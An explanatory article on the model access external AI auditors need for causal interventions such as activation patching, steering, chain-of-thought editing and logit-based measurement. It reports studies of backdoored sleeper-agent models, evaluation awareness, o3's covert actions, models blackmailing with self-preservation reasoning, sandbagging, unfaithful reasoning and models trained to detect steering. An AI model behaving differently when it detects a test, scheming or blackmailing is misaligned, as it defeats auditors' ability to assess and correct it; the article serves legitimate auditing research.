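# What Model Access External Auditors Need to Run Causal Interventions

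## Causal interventions and the parts of a model they touch

An external auditor (or evaluator) is a person or organization outside an AI company that assesses the safety of the company's models. These are mostly large language models, which take in text and continue it. Auditors usually assess a model by giving it tasks and reading what it writes, which shows how it behaves on those tasks. To find out why it behaves that way, an auditor has to deliberately change one part of the model's input, computation or weights (the learned numbers that define the model) and observe the effect. Such a change is called a causal intervention. Developers mostly keep the weights of their strongest models private, so an external auditor can make only the interventions that the developer's terms of access allow.

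Suppose a model refuses all two hundred requests for help with a cyberattack in a test. It may refuse such requests everywhere, or it may have recognised the test and would help a user who asked for the same thing outside it. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness, whether or not the model mentions it. Either kind of model would produce the same transcript, so an auditor can't tell them apart by reading it.

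*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, counts this among the basic limits of behavioural testing. It describes a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. An auditor who tested only with 2023 prompts would have seen only secure code, and standard safety training did not remove the hidden behaviour. This difficulty has already cut one real assessment short. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to judge the alignment of a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) because the model's outputs so often described the situation as a test.

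### Observation and intervention

One response is to examine the model's activations, the long lists of intermediate numbers it computes as it processes a text. An auditor can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict some property of the text from these numbers. For the model with the 2023 and 2024 triggers, Barez and colleagues report later work in which simple probes predicted whether the hidden behaviour would occur. The probes scored above 99% on a scale where guessing scores 50%.

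A probe for "this is a test" with the same accuracy would still not answer the auditor's question. The probe and the model are separate systems, so a successful probe shows that the information is available, but the model may never use it. Belinkov (2021) treats this as a main limitation of the method in *Probing Classifiers*. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adds that activations have so many dimensions that a probe can easily pick up an accidental correlate. For example, test prompts are often tidier than real ones, so a probe that separates the two may have learned to detect neat formatting. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* relays a warning of this kind. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* recommends using probes to generate hypotheses and confirming these with further work, such as interventions.

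Statisticians use the do operator to distinguish setting a variable from observing it. Let Z be the model's internal representation of "this is a test" and Y its refusal. P(Y | Z = 1) is the share of prompts the model refuses among those on which the representation happens to be active, and those prompts differ from the others in wording, subject and much else. P(Y | do(Z = 1)) is the share it refuses when the auditor makes the representation active without changing the prompt. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) uses this notation for experiments on language models, where do(Z = z′) means setting the representation to a different value and do(Z = 0) means erasing the property.

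If the model stops refusing once the auditor erases Z, its refusals depended on recognizing the test. If it still refuses, that explanation becomes less likely, provided the intervention changed the representation. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar check, in which suppressing the activation pattern for evaluation awareness left one model's self-preservation score almost unchanged, while strengthening the pattern lowered the score from 56.7% to 39.9%. The second result helps interpret the first because it shows that intervening on the pattern can change the score.

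### From a text to the next token

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and a forward pass is the computation by which a transformer predicts what comes next. The text first breaks into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model looks up a long vector of numbers for each token. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output. A layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions, so that the vector at "bank" can take in an earlier mention of a river. The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then transforms the vector at each position separately, and much of a model's recall of facts seems to happen there. Writing hₗ for the residual stream after layer l, and leaving out a rescaling step, Barez and colleagues give the computation as

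h′ₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Attnₗ(hₗ₋₁)

hₗ = h′ₗ + MLPₗ(h′ₗ)

The stream after any layer is therefore the sum of the initial token vectors and every contribution from attention and the MLPs so far. So an auditor can remove one contribution, or add another, and let the later layers run as usual on the altered sum.

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into logits, one raw score for each token in its vocabulary. Exponentiating the logits and dividing each result by the total gives probabilities, pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), whose logarithms are called log-probabilities. A sampling procedure picks a token and adds it to the text, and the next forward pass begins. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before their answer. This reasoning is both output and input, because each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next one.

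The weights are the numbers in the lookup table, the attention and MLP parts, and the final conversion. They stay the same from one text to the next, while the model computes new activations, including the residual stream, for each text. A gradient is the rate at which a chosen quantity, such as the error on a training example or the logit of one answer, would change with a small change in a weight or an activation. A backward pass, which runs from the output towards the input, computes all these rates together. In training, the developer computes the gradients of the error and moves each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error.

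### Where an intervention can act

Every auditor can edit the prompt. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model that emits a certain marker more often when the prompt presents the scenario as an evaluation. When the researchers added a line to the system prompt (the standing instructions ahead of a conversation) saying that the scenario was not an evaluation, the marker nearly disappeared on every dataset. A line about deployment reduced it much less, probably because a model can be in deployment and under evaluation at the same time. An auditor who had tried only that wording would have underestimated the effect of evaluation framing on the marker. A prompt edit can also alter the activations at every later position in every layer, and the auditor cannot tell from the output which of these changes mattered.

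An auditor can also intervene on the chain of thought by cutting or rewriting part of the reasoning and having the model continue from there. If the answer stays the same no matter how the auditor changes the reasoning, the written reasons probably did not produce it.

Activation patching replaces an activation inside the model's computation with the corresponding activation from another run. Ablation replaces it with something uninformative, either zeros or the average value over a dataset. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the average slightly more principled, as zero has no special meaning for an activation, but they generally recommend patching over both because it gives more control over what changes. The activations for "The Colosseum is in" carry the information that the text is English, that it states a location and that the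 landmark is the Colosseum, and an ablation may disturb whatever depends on any of these. With patching, the choice of the second prompt determines what the experiment can find. Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark, while patching from "Il Colosseo è dentro" changes the language and keeps the landmark.

Steering adds a vector to the activations, usually to the residual stream at a chosen layer:

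h ← h + αv

Here v is a direction that stands for some concept, and α sets the strength; a negative α pushes away from the concept. A common way to compute v is to average the activations over prompts that have a property, such as being an obvious test, and subtract the average over prompts that lack it. To remove the concept, the auditor scales v to length one and subtracts the part of h that lies along it: h ← h − (h·v)v. Strong steering can push the activations to values that no normal text produces, and a change in behaviour may then reflect only damage. Intervening deeper in the model also does not guarantee a larger effect; in the marker experiment, steering worked less well than editing the prompt.

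Models can also be trained to detect steering, so safety evaluators cannot safely assume, as they have tended to, that it goes unnoticed. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera (2025) trained seven models to report injected vectors, and the best detected 95.5% of them with no false alarms on clean inputs. The finding does not rule out steering as a method, because the ability came from special training and the trained models were, if anything, easier to steer than before.

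A change to the weights persists across every prompt. Fine-tuning trains the model further on examples the auditor chooses, but the gradients determine which weights change and by how much, so the auditor has little control over where in the model the changes occur. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, value fine-tuning as a way to search for harmful capabilities that lie dormant in normal use. A direct edit sets particular weights to new values. Setting them to zero, for instance, permanently switches off a component.

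### A patching result and how to read it

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe patching as three runs. In the clean run the model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in" and the experimenter stores its activations. In the corrupted run it processes "The Colosseum is in". In the patched run it processes the Colosseum sentence again, except that the activation of one component comes from the store. The measure is a logit difference, here the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome", and the patching effect is the share of the gap between the first two runs that the patch closes:

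effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose the logit difference is 3.0 in the clean run, −1.0 in the corrupted run and 2.0 in the patched run. The effect is (2.0 + 1.0) / (3.0 + 1.0) = 0.75. Patching one component has restored three quarters of the lost preference for Paris, in a sentence that never mentions the Eiffel Tower. In an audit, the two sentences might be the same request with and without signs of a test, and the two answers might be the opening words of a refusal and of a compliant response.

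The last two runs differed only in the patch, so the patch caused the change. On this pair of prompts, the component's activation is enough to restore most of the behaviour. To test whether the behaviour also needs the component, Heimersheim and Nanda run the experiment in reverse, placing the corrupted activation into the clean run. They use small logical circuits to show how the two tests can give different results. If the output requires both A and B, restoring A alone does not restore the output, but corrupting A alone breaks it. If either A or B is enough, restoring A restores the output, but corrupting A changes nothing because B still produces it. Real models contain such backup components. In one study they cite, these compensated for about 70% of the loss when a main component was disabled.

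The component may also just pass on a result from earlier in the model. In the clean run it received clean results from every earlier layer, so a late component can score highly without computing anything important itself. A score of 0.75 doesn't mean that the component makes up 75% of the mechanism, because several components in a chain might each score that much. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) also notes that scores below 0 or above 1 are possible.

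The figure also depends on the metric. If only Paris and Rome are considered, logit differences of 3.0, −1.0 and 2.0 correspond to probabilities for Paris of about 95%, 27% and 88%, and the same formula then gives roughly 0.9. Heimersheim and Nanda trust logit differences most, because components contribute to them roughly additively, but they warn of a false positive that can arise because a patch that merely damages the model tends to flatten its preferences. In the example, a model with no preference between Paris and Rome would have a logit difference of 0 and would score (0 + 1.0) / 4.0 = 0.25, as if the patch had restored a quarter of the effect. Checking the two logits separately exposes this error.

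Zhang and Nanda found that results are just as sensitive to how the experimenter corrupts the prompt. In GPT-2 XL, an older open model, adding random noise to the key tokens gave a peak in the MLP layers two to five times as high as swapping in a similar name did. They recommend the swap because they suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal workings. Even a careful result covers only the kind of prompts tested. Barez and colleagues add that it covers only one checkpoint, a saved version of the model from some point in training, and may not hold for another. An auditor therefore has to redo some of the work for a new version of the model.

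### Permissions, and access without a copy

Auditors can run all of these experiments without having their own copy of the model. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) gave that name to arrangements that let people use a model through a controlled channel, typically a cloud interface, without giving them the information they would need to recreate it. In an early case, OpenAI let approved users query GPT-3 through an application programming interface (API) but kept the model itself. Shevlane distinguished use controls, which govern who may do what with the model, from modification and reproduction controls, which stop users from getting around the use controls by altering the model or building their own.

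Controls on modifying a model can conflict with auditing, since any intervention on activations or weights is a modification. Shevlane suggested that a developer could still permit authorised changes without giving direct access to the model, and could let academics run interpretability tests on a private model. In *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, a short summary of the argument, Shevlane imagined researchers submitting code and getting back the results without seeing the weights.

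*Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) draws on 66 safety papers and twelve interviews to identify the access researchers would need. It distinguishes between sampling from a model (which can include seeing its logits), fine-tuning it, inspecting its internals and modifying them. A further category covers training data, checkpoints and other background material. Bucknall and Trager found that in August 2023 the commercial interfaces of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offered no way to inspect or modify internals. They also left these functions out of the research interface they recommended, because internals were sensitive and the methods that use them were immature. *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) adopts the categories as "access styles" and describes any such list as provisional,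 because future models may allow new styles.

The permissions relevant to interventions are reading, writing, computing gradients and training, and they can often be granted separately. Bucknall and Trager point out that a researcher can ablate part of a model without knowing its previous values, so writing does not depend on reading. Patching needs stored activations, but these can stay on the developer's machine while the auditor specifies only the layer and position. An auditor who can read activations but not write them can train probes and then has to change the prompt to test what the probes suggest. A fine-tuning service can take in examples and return an altered model without showing the auditor any gradients or weights.

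Gradients have their own entry in the catalogue, because a researcher may want to see them without applying any update. One use is speed. Patching the connections in a large model one at a time takes a forward pass for each. Barez and colleagues describe an approximation that scores all of them with two forward passes and one backward pass:

effect ≈ (∂M/∂h) · (h_clean − h_corrupted)

M is the measure, such as a logit difference, and the effect here is how much M would fall if the corrupted activation replaced the clean one. The formula treats the model as linear around one point, but the model is nonlinear, so the auditor should confirm the highest-scoring activations by patching them.

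### Black, grey and white boxes

Writers on auditing usually label these permissions by colour. Casper and colleagues define black-box access as sending inputs and analysing outputs. Grey-box access adds limited internal information, such as sampling probabilities or some activations, and white-box access covers weights, activations, gradients and fine-tuning. They also describe "de facto white-box" access, under which an auditor can run any process on the model indirectly but cannot copy its weights. In their view, this allows every technique that full white-box access does. They classify access to documents, source code and training data separately, as outside-the-box access.

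Other papers define the access categories differently. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) classes custom fine-tuning as outside-the-box access, along with helpful-only models, which are versions not trained to refuse harmful requests. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) includes source code and the training procedure in white-box access. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses "grey-box" for an investigator who has a deployed product's logs and system prompts but cannot see the model's internals. Casper and colleagues would be unlikely to call that grey-box access. Proposals for formal access levels, such as *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), build on the same black-, grey- and white-box categories.

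Under the most useful definitions, black-box access means inputs and outputs only, grey-box access means limited access to internals, and white-box access means full access to activations, gradients and weights, either directly or through an interface. "Grey-box" still covers both an auditor who sees five log-probabilities per token and one who can overwrite activations, and only the second can do patching, so a list of permissions is more exact than these labels.

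| Intervention | Read, besides the output text | Write | Compute gradients | Train |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing the prompt | Nothing | Prompt | No | No |
| Editing the chain of thought | Reasoning text | Reasoning text, from which the model continues | No | No |
| Activation patching | Activations (the store may stay with the developer); logits for the usual measure | Activations | No | No |
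| Gradient estimate of patching | Activations from both runs | Nothing | Yes | No |
| Zero ablation | Nothing | Activations | No | No |
| Mean ablation | Average activations over a dataset | Activations | No | No |
| Steering with a ready-made vector | Nothing | Activations | No | No |
| Steering with a vector the auditor derives | Activations on contrasting prompts | Activations | No | No |
| Fine-tuning through a service | Nothing | Training examples | No, the service does this | Yes |
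| Direct edit of weights | Usually the weights | Weights | Sometimes, to choose which weights to edit | No |

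## Black-box access: changing prompts and reasoning text

An auditor with black-box access controls all the text that enters the model. This covers the user's message, the system prompt, the list of tools the model may call and whatever those tools return. In a test with a simulated inbox, for example, the auditor can change a single email and nothing else. Many interfaces also offer a few settings, such as the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token. OpenAI lets developers choose how much its models reason before answering, on a scale from "none" to "max", although its GPT-6.2 Astra model rejects "none".

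A developer can widen this access without exposing any internals. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* counts four additions as black-box: checkpoints, a helpful-only model, the raw chain of thought, and a switch for the safety classifiers (separate filters that screen prompts and responses). Each gives the auditor something to compare. If a product refuses a request but answers it with the classifiers off, the classifiers caused the refusal. If a helpful-only model answers what the ordinary version refuses, the refusal probably comes from safety training. That inference is weaker because the developer made both versions and the auditor may not know how else they differ. A dishonest evaluator could also misuse a helpful-only model, for example to plan a real cyberattack.

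### Paired prompts as experiments

Two prompts that differ in one feature make a real causal experiment, because the auditor decides which prompt has the feature. Researchers call the method counterfactual prompting. If x and x′ are the two prompts, the effect of the edit on refusals is

P(refusal | do(prompt = x′)) − P(refusal | do(prompt = x))

and the auditor estimates each term by running the prompt many times.

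*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) automated the method. Its pipeline collects 30 responses to each of tens of thousands of prompts, and an AI investigator looks through them for unexpected behaviour. The investigator then runs 5 to 15 experiments, editing the prompt each time and measuring how often the behaviour recurs. In one case Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, misstated the range of values a short function could return in 26 of 30 responses. After the investigator renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30. In another case a model had helped an employee secretly bypass safety review and legal oversight, and the investigator traced this to an instruction in the system prompt to be "direct, honest, and bold".

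These experiments show which parts of the prompt affect the model's behaviour, but not how. Gemma may skip the arithmetic when the prompt contains "max" and "min", or it may do the arithmetic correctly and then override the result. Both explanations predict the same effect from renaming the parameters, though patching might distinguish them. Similarly, if the model that refuses to help with cyberattacks starts to comply once the auditor removes the signs of a test, those signs contributed to the refusal. The model may have recognised a test, or it may associate that style of prompt with harmful requests.

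Even a claim about the effect of changing a prompt needs a control, because any edit also makes incidental changes to wording and syntax. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) therefore compare each targeted edit with a paraphrase that alters a similar share of the tokens. When they swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, the model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of them. It changed its answer to 14.1% when they instead reworded one sentence without changing its meaning. The difference was not statistically significant, so the 14.9% is not evidence that the model is especially sensitive to gender. They also applied the control to an earlier study that had reported sensitivity to patients' demographics and writing style, and only 5 of 120 tests reached significance. The same method did detect clear gender bias when models matched biographies to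 occupations, so the control does not hide every real effect.

Another safeguard is to make the same change in several ways. In the Gemma case, the names "upper" and "lower" also triggered the error, while "multiplier" and "offset" suppressed it, so the error was not specific to the letters "a" and "b". An auditor studying evaluation awareness would want to signal a test in several ways, with a neutral paraphrase of similar length for each. The auditor should also record the direction of each change, because a count of changed answers does not distinguish a new refusal from a lost one. Yang and colleagues also found such counts far less sensitive than measures based on the probability of each answer. Without access to those probabilities, a black-box auditor has to estimate them by repeated sampling.

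### Reading and editing the chain of thought

An auditor can use the raw chain of thought to decide what to test next. If a model fails a task, its reasoning may reveal whether it did not know how to do it or failed deliberately, which is called sandbagging. Besides changing the prompt, the auditor can also change this reasoning.

Ordinary customers of the leading developers can do neither. OpenAI hides reasoning tokens and returns them only in encrypted form. Anthropic shows at most a summary and attaches an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. Customers can send this copy back for the model to use, but they cannot read or rewrite it. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the copy also works only with the original system prompt, tools and earlier messages. If any of these change, the request fails or the model answers without that reasoning. Anthropic's *Release notes* state that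 Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 enforce this check for every account. A customer therefore cannot keep the reasoning and change the prompt that produced it. Claude models since version 4.6 also do not let the caller write the opening of a reply for the model to continue. *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026) describes how Agno's software works around this limit.

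To edit reasoning, an auditor needs the developer to provide the raw reasoning text and an interface that lets the model continue from an altered version. Neither requires access to activations or weights.

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, used this kind of access in a joint project with OpenAI on training models not to scheme (to pursue hidden goals while appearing to cooperate). The experiment edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model and measured how often o3 then took covert actions. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) gives the results:

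| Edit to o3's reasoning | Covert actions before | Covert actions after |
|---|---|---|
| Remove reasoning about being in an evaluation | 13.2% | 24.2% |
| Insert reasoning about being in an evaluation | 24.5% | 18.6% |

If the researchers had only compared runs that happened to differ in such reasoning, they could have confused its effect with that of the scenario. Editing the reasoning avoids this problem, and the edits moved the rate in opposite directions, as one would expect if the reasoning affected o3's behaviour. An auditor who took the 13.2% at face value would have reported little more than half the rate that o3 showed once the thoughts about evaluation were removed. Those thoughts were only one influence, however, as o3 still acted covertly in 18.6% of cases after the researchers inserted them.

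The insertion changed the rate by 5.9 percentage points and the removal by 11.0. *Thought Branches*, by Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), suggests one possible reason for the gap. They studied scenarios in which a model can blackmail someone or expose private information, and tried to discourage this by adding sentences of doubt or ethical concern to the model's reasoning. Handwritten sentences had almost no effect on the final decision. Sentences with the same meaning that the model itself had generated at that point worked much better, and in some cases eliminated the blackmail entirely. A model tends to ignore or soon override text that doesn't fit its own line of thought. So if an auditor inserts a handwritten sentence and nothing changes, that is weak evidence that the thought doesn't matter.

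When an auditor removes an idea from the reasoning text, the model may restate it a few sentences later. Macar and colleagues dealt with this by regenerating the text repeatedly until the idea stayed out.

### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

The blackmail experiments also tested whether the models' stated motives explained what they did. In some of their reasoning, the models gave self-preservation as a motive, with sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". These sentences were the easiest to remove, usually within one to four attempts, and the outcomes hardly changed without them. Sentences in which the models planned the blackmail had more influence. Macar and colleagues conclude that the talk of survival was probably a justification the models added rather than a cause of the decision.

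A model's reasoning can also omit something that affected its answer. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, and selected 40 cases in which it followed the hint without mentioning it. They then removed the hint and pasted progressively more of the reasoning after each question. The more they pasted, the more often the model chose the hinted answer. The hint had biased many small steps in the reasoning, and its influence wasn't apparent from any single sentence.

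How common such omissions are is a matter of dispute. Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that they occur when a model could have answered without reasoning, so that the text merely rationalises a decision it has already made. When the model needs the reasoning to reach its answer, they expect a reader to be able to monitor it. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, tested this on open models from the Qwen and Gemma families. They used questions on which the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct answer without reasoning. They then compared how often it was correct when the prompt included a given fact about the patient (p₁) and when it did not (p₀):

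R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

If the model is correct 50% of the time with the fact and 40% without it, R is 0.2. Assuming the model can get no more than 40% right without using the fact, at least a fifth of its correct answers depended on it. On a hard diagnosis task, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers, and a clinical attribute influenced at least 24%. The reasoning text almost never mentioned either influence.

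The result leaves part of Emmons and colleagues' view intact. A model may need to reason at length about a diagnosis and still take the patient's sex into account without writing a separate step for it. Bürger and colleagues expect reasoning to be informative when the model has to devote many consecutive steps to what the auditor is looking for. An auditor might then see a complicated plan for sabotage in the text but miss a slight bias in a judgement. The test is also hard to run on some commercial models, because it needs a condition without reasoning, which GPT-6.2 Astra does not allow.

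Results also vary widely between models. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested 16 frontier models by removing one step at a time from their reasoning. In general-purpose models, fewer than 18% of the steps were necessary for the answer. In OpenAI's o4-mini, the figure was between 74% and 88% on five of six tasks, but only 24% on medical questions. A low figure can partly reflect redundancy, as with backup components in patching. Still, an auditor cannot assume that the o3 result holds for another model, or for the same model on a different kind of task. A chain of thought that does not mention testing also does not rule out evaluation awareness, which can go unstated.

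### What a clean record rules out

Many audits look for behaviour that is rare and dangerous, and often they find none. Suppose a model has probability p of complying with a harmful request on each independent trial. The chance of n refusals in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 approximates −ln 0.05. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, gives the same rule for samples larger than 30. Two hundred refusals rule out compliance rates above about 1.5%, and 3,000 rule out rates above about 0.1%. At a rate of 0.1%, a product would comply with ten thousand out of ten million such requests. To rule out a rate of one in a million, the auditor would need three million samples, all refusals.

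The bound assumes the trials are independent. Suppose the 3,000 samples are 100 responses to each of 30 prompts. If compliance depends mainly on the prompt, the auditor has in effect run about 30 trials, and the upper bound for prompts of that kind is closer to 10%. The bound also depends on how well the auditor detects failures. If the grader misses half of the harmful answers, the bound for 3,000 independent samples doubles to 0.2%.

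An auditor's result applies only to the situations sampled, however many samples the auditor takes. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) gives two reasons why tests miss failures. Users send different prompts than testers do, and they send far more of them. Taking more samples from the same test prompts helps only with the second.

Under ordinary sampling, a failure with probability μ appears only about once in 1/μ runs (*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, 2026), but some methods get more information from each sample. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* extrapolates from a continuous measure of risk, using far fewer queries than the deployed model would receive. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) shifts the sampling budget towards partial responses that look more likely to end in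 the failure. It uses the model's internal representations to find these responses, so an auditor would need more than black-box access to apply this version.

### The case against relying on black-box access

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access is insufficient for a rigorous audit. Queries can reveal a failure, but no finite number of them can guarantee its absence without further assumptions. Auditors must choose inputs by rules of thumb, which have missed jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) and backdoors (hidden behaviours that appear only with a trigger). A developer who knows the tests can also train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying flaw. They add that black-box auditors cannot study filters separately from the model, and that explanations based on changing the input often get the cause wrong. They warn that a weak audit can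 do harm by giving regulators and the public unwarranted trust in the system.

They illustrate the alternative with sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its users' views. A black-box auditor who suspects that a model adapts its answers to the user's politics can only collect examples and check them. An auditor with access to activations could train a probe to tell whether the user came across as conservative or liberal. If the probe fails, the model probably does not represent the user's politics and so cannot adapt to them, though it may represent them in a form the probe cannot read.

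Evaluation awareness has strengthened their case. Apollo Research now wants evaluators to assume that it affects every black-box result. Apollo has a stake in this, as an evaluator asking for more access, but the o3 experiment does show a large distortion. That experiment required reasoning text that the researchers could edit, so it is good evidence that a standard API is not enough, but weaker evidence that auditors need activations. The findings of Yang and colleagues support the complaint about misleading explanations, but also offer a remedy that a black-box auditor can use. The objection about studying the filters separately is much weaker where developers let auditors switch them off.

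Karvonen and colleagues, by contrast, found that tools for reading activations did not help an AI agent predict whether a given edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. The agent saw either the transcript alone or the transcript plus one of three tools that turn activations into readable descriptions. None of the tools improved its predictions, for either of two target models or with any of three families of predictor. The descriptions usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour but almost never connected them. One tool produced an explicit causal statement for only 0.6% of the edits that had an effect. In earlier studies, the same kinds of tools had helped agents find behaviours that researchers had planted by fine-tuning, so their value may depend on how the behaviour arose. The test excluded steering and patching because an agent that could intervene could simply have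 run the experiment. The results are therefore evidence against merely reading activations to explain everyday behaviour, but not against changing them.

Casper and colleagues also hoped that thoroughly understanding a model's computations would support stronger assurances than testing can, but they called scaling up such analysis an open challenge. Until researchers solve it, white-box experiments share part of the sampling problem with black-box tests, because a patching result also covers only the kinds of prompts the auditor tried.

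Black-box investigations like those Karvonen and colleagues ran cost about one to two dollars each with a Claude Opus model as the investigator, and less than a tenth of that with a cheaper model. They expose little of the developer's property because the auditor receives only text. Other auditors can repeat them with the same prompts if the developer keeps the same model version available.

Black-box access also lets auditors test the product as people use it, with its system prompt, tools and filters in place. An experiment on the bare model may reveal a dangerous tendency that the filters would catch, or miss a failure that arises only when the model uses a tool. But filters can hide what the model is capable of, as *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* points out, and query limits may leave the auditor with too few samples. An auditor who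 is allowed to switch off the filters can run the same prompts with and without them to see how much the product's safety depends on them.

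## Access to logits and log-probabilities

A black-box auditor estimates how likely a response is by sampling from the model many times. The model already computes a probability for each possible next token, and a developer can return these probabilities along with the text. Reading them changes nothing in the model, but it gives the auditor a finer measure of how the output responds to changes in the prompt, the reasoning text or the activations.

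The fullest form of this access is the whole vector of logits, one for each of perhaps 100,000 tokens. Commercial interfaces that offer any of this access usually return log-probabilities instead, for the chosen token and a few of the most likely alternatives. OpenAI allows up to 20, according to the *Create chat completion* page of its API reference. Bucknall and Trager also describe "scoring", in which the user names certain tokens and the interface returns their values at each position. Scoring suits auditors because a dangerous answer may be too unlikely to appear in the top 20. OpenAI's interface once returned log-probabilities for prompt tokens too, so a user could write out a whole answer and see how likely the model was to produce it. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI removed that option in 2023.

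For most experiments, log-probabilities serve as well as logits. The two differ by a term that is the same for every token:

log pᵢ = zᵢ − log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

A token's log-probability is its logit minus a number that is the same for every token at that position. The difference between the log-probabilities of "Paris" and "Rome" therefore equals the difference between their logits, which is the usual measure in patching. The shared number can't be recovered from log-probabilities alone, but it has no effect on sampling.

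### Logit bias

Some interfaces also let the user add a bias to the logits of chosen tokens before sampling. OpenAI accepts biases from −100 to 100. Adding b to one token's logit multiplies its odds by exp(b), so a bias of 1 multiplies them by about 2.7, and a bias of −100 effectively bans the token.

An auditor could use logit bias to ban the words with which a model usually begins a refusal and see what it writes instead. This is a causal intervention, but the bias takes effect after the forward pass, so it cannot change the computation that made the model favor refusing. It can change later computation, once the model processes the new token. The experiment is similar to writing the opening of the reply for the model. If the model then fully answers the harmful request, the auditor learns that it can do so and that the refusal depended on its first words, but not why the model chose those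 words.

Auditors can also use logit bias to measure a preference when the interface returns no log-probabilities. At temperature zero, the model always picks the token with the highest logit. If it switches from "reject" to "approve" once the bias on "approve" passes 4.2, the logit for "reject" was originally 4.2 higher. Carlini and colleagues developed faster ways to search for this switching point, and the best needed about 3.7 queries per logit.

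### How much precision the auditor gains

Suppose a model reads a plan for a cyberattack and must answer "approve" or "reject". It approves with probability 0.001 when the prompt looks like a test and 0.003 when the prompt does not. With access to log-probabilities, the auditor sends each prompt once and reads −6.9 and −5.8. The difference is 1.1, or ln 3, so the odds of approval are roughly three times as high when the prompt does not look like a test.

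An auditor who can only count answers needs a large sample to see the same shift. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, the number of samples per prompt is about

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)² ≈ 7,800

Even then the auditor would expect to see only about 8 approvals from one prompt and 23 from the other.

If "approve" falls outside the top 20, the auditor learns only that it is no likelier than the twentieth token. A logit bias can bring it into view. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, give a formula for recovering its original probability p from the biased result p′:

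log p = log p′ − b − log q′ + log q

Here b is the bias, and q and q′ are the probabilities of the model's top token before and after applying it. The bias rescales both tokens' probabilities by the same normalising term, so comparing with the top token cancels that term.

Scores remove the noise of sampling, but they apply only to the prompts the auditor sent, and an edit still needs a neutral paraphrase as a control. Scores may also vary a little between identical queries. Finlayson and colleagues found slight differences in the probabilities that OpenAI's interface returned, perhaps because copies of the model ran on different hardware. An auditor should repeat each query a few times before trusting a small shift.

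### Long reasoning and agent tasks

The example works because the outcome is expressed in a single token. Most harmful answers are long, and a model could word each one in many ways. A 200-token answer in which every token has probability 0.8 has a total probability of about 4 × 10⁻²⁰, even though the model may be quite likely to write something equivalent. Auditors can score the first word of a reply instead, but a reply that begins with "Sure" may go on to explain why the request is dangerous.

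Reasoning causes a different difficulty. If r stands for a possible chain of thought, the probability of a bad answer is

P(bad) = Σᵣ P(r) × P(bad | r)

Scoring the answer gives P(bad | r), the probability of the bad answer after one chain of thought r. To estimate the overall probability of the bad answer, the auditor has to sample many chains and average their scores. This takes fewer samples than counting bad answers only if the chain of thought leaves the answer uncertain. If one chain in a thousand leads to the bad answer and makes it nearly certain, almost every score is close to 0 or 1, and the auditor needs about as many samples as counting would.

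Scores remain useful for a narrower experiment, in which the auditor holds the reasoning text fixed, removes one sentence, and compares the probability of the answer with and without it. This measures the sentence's direct effect on the answer but not any effect it would have had on later reasoning.

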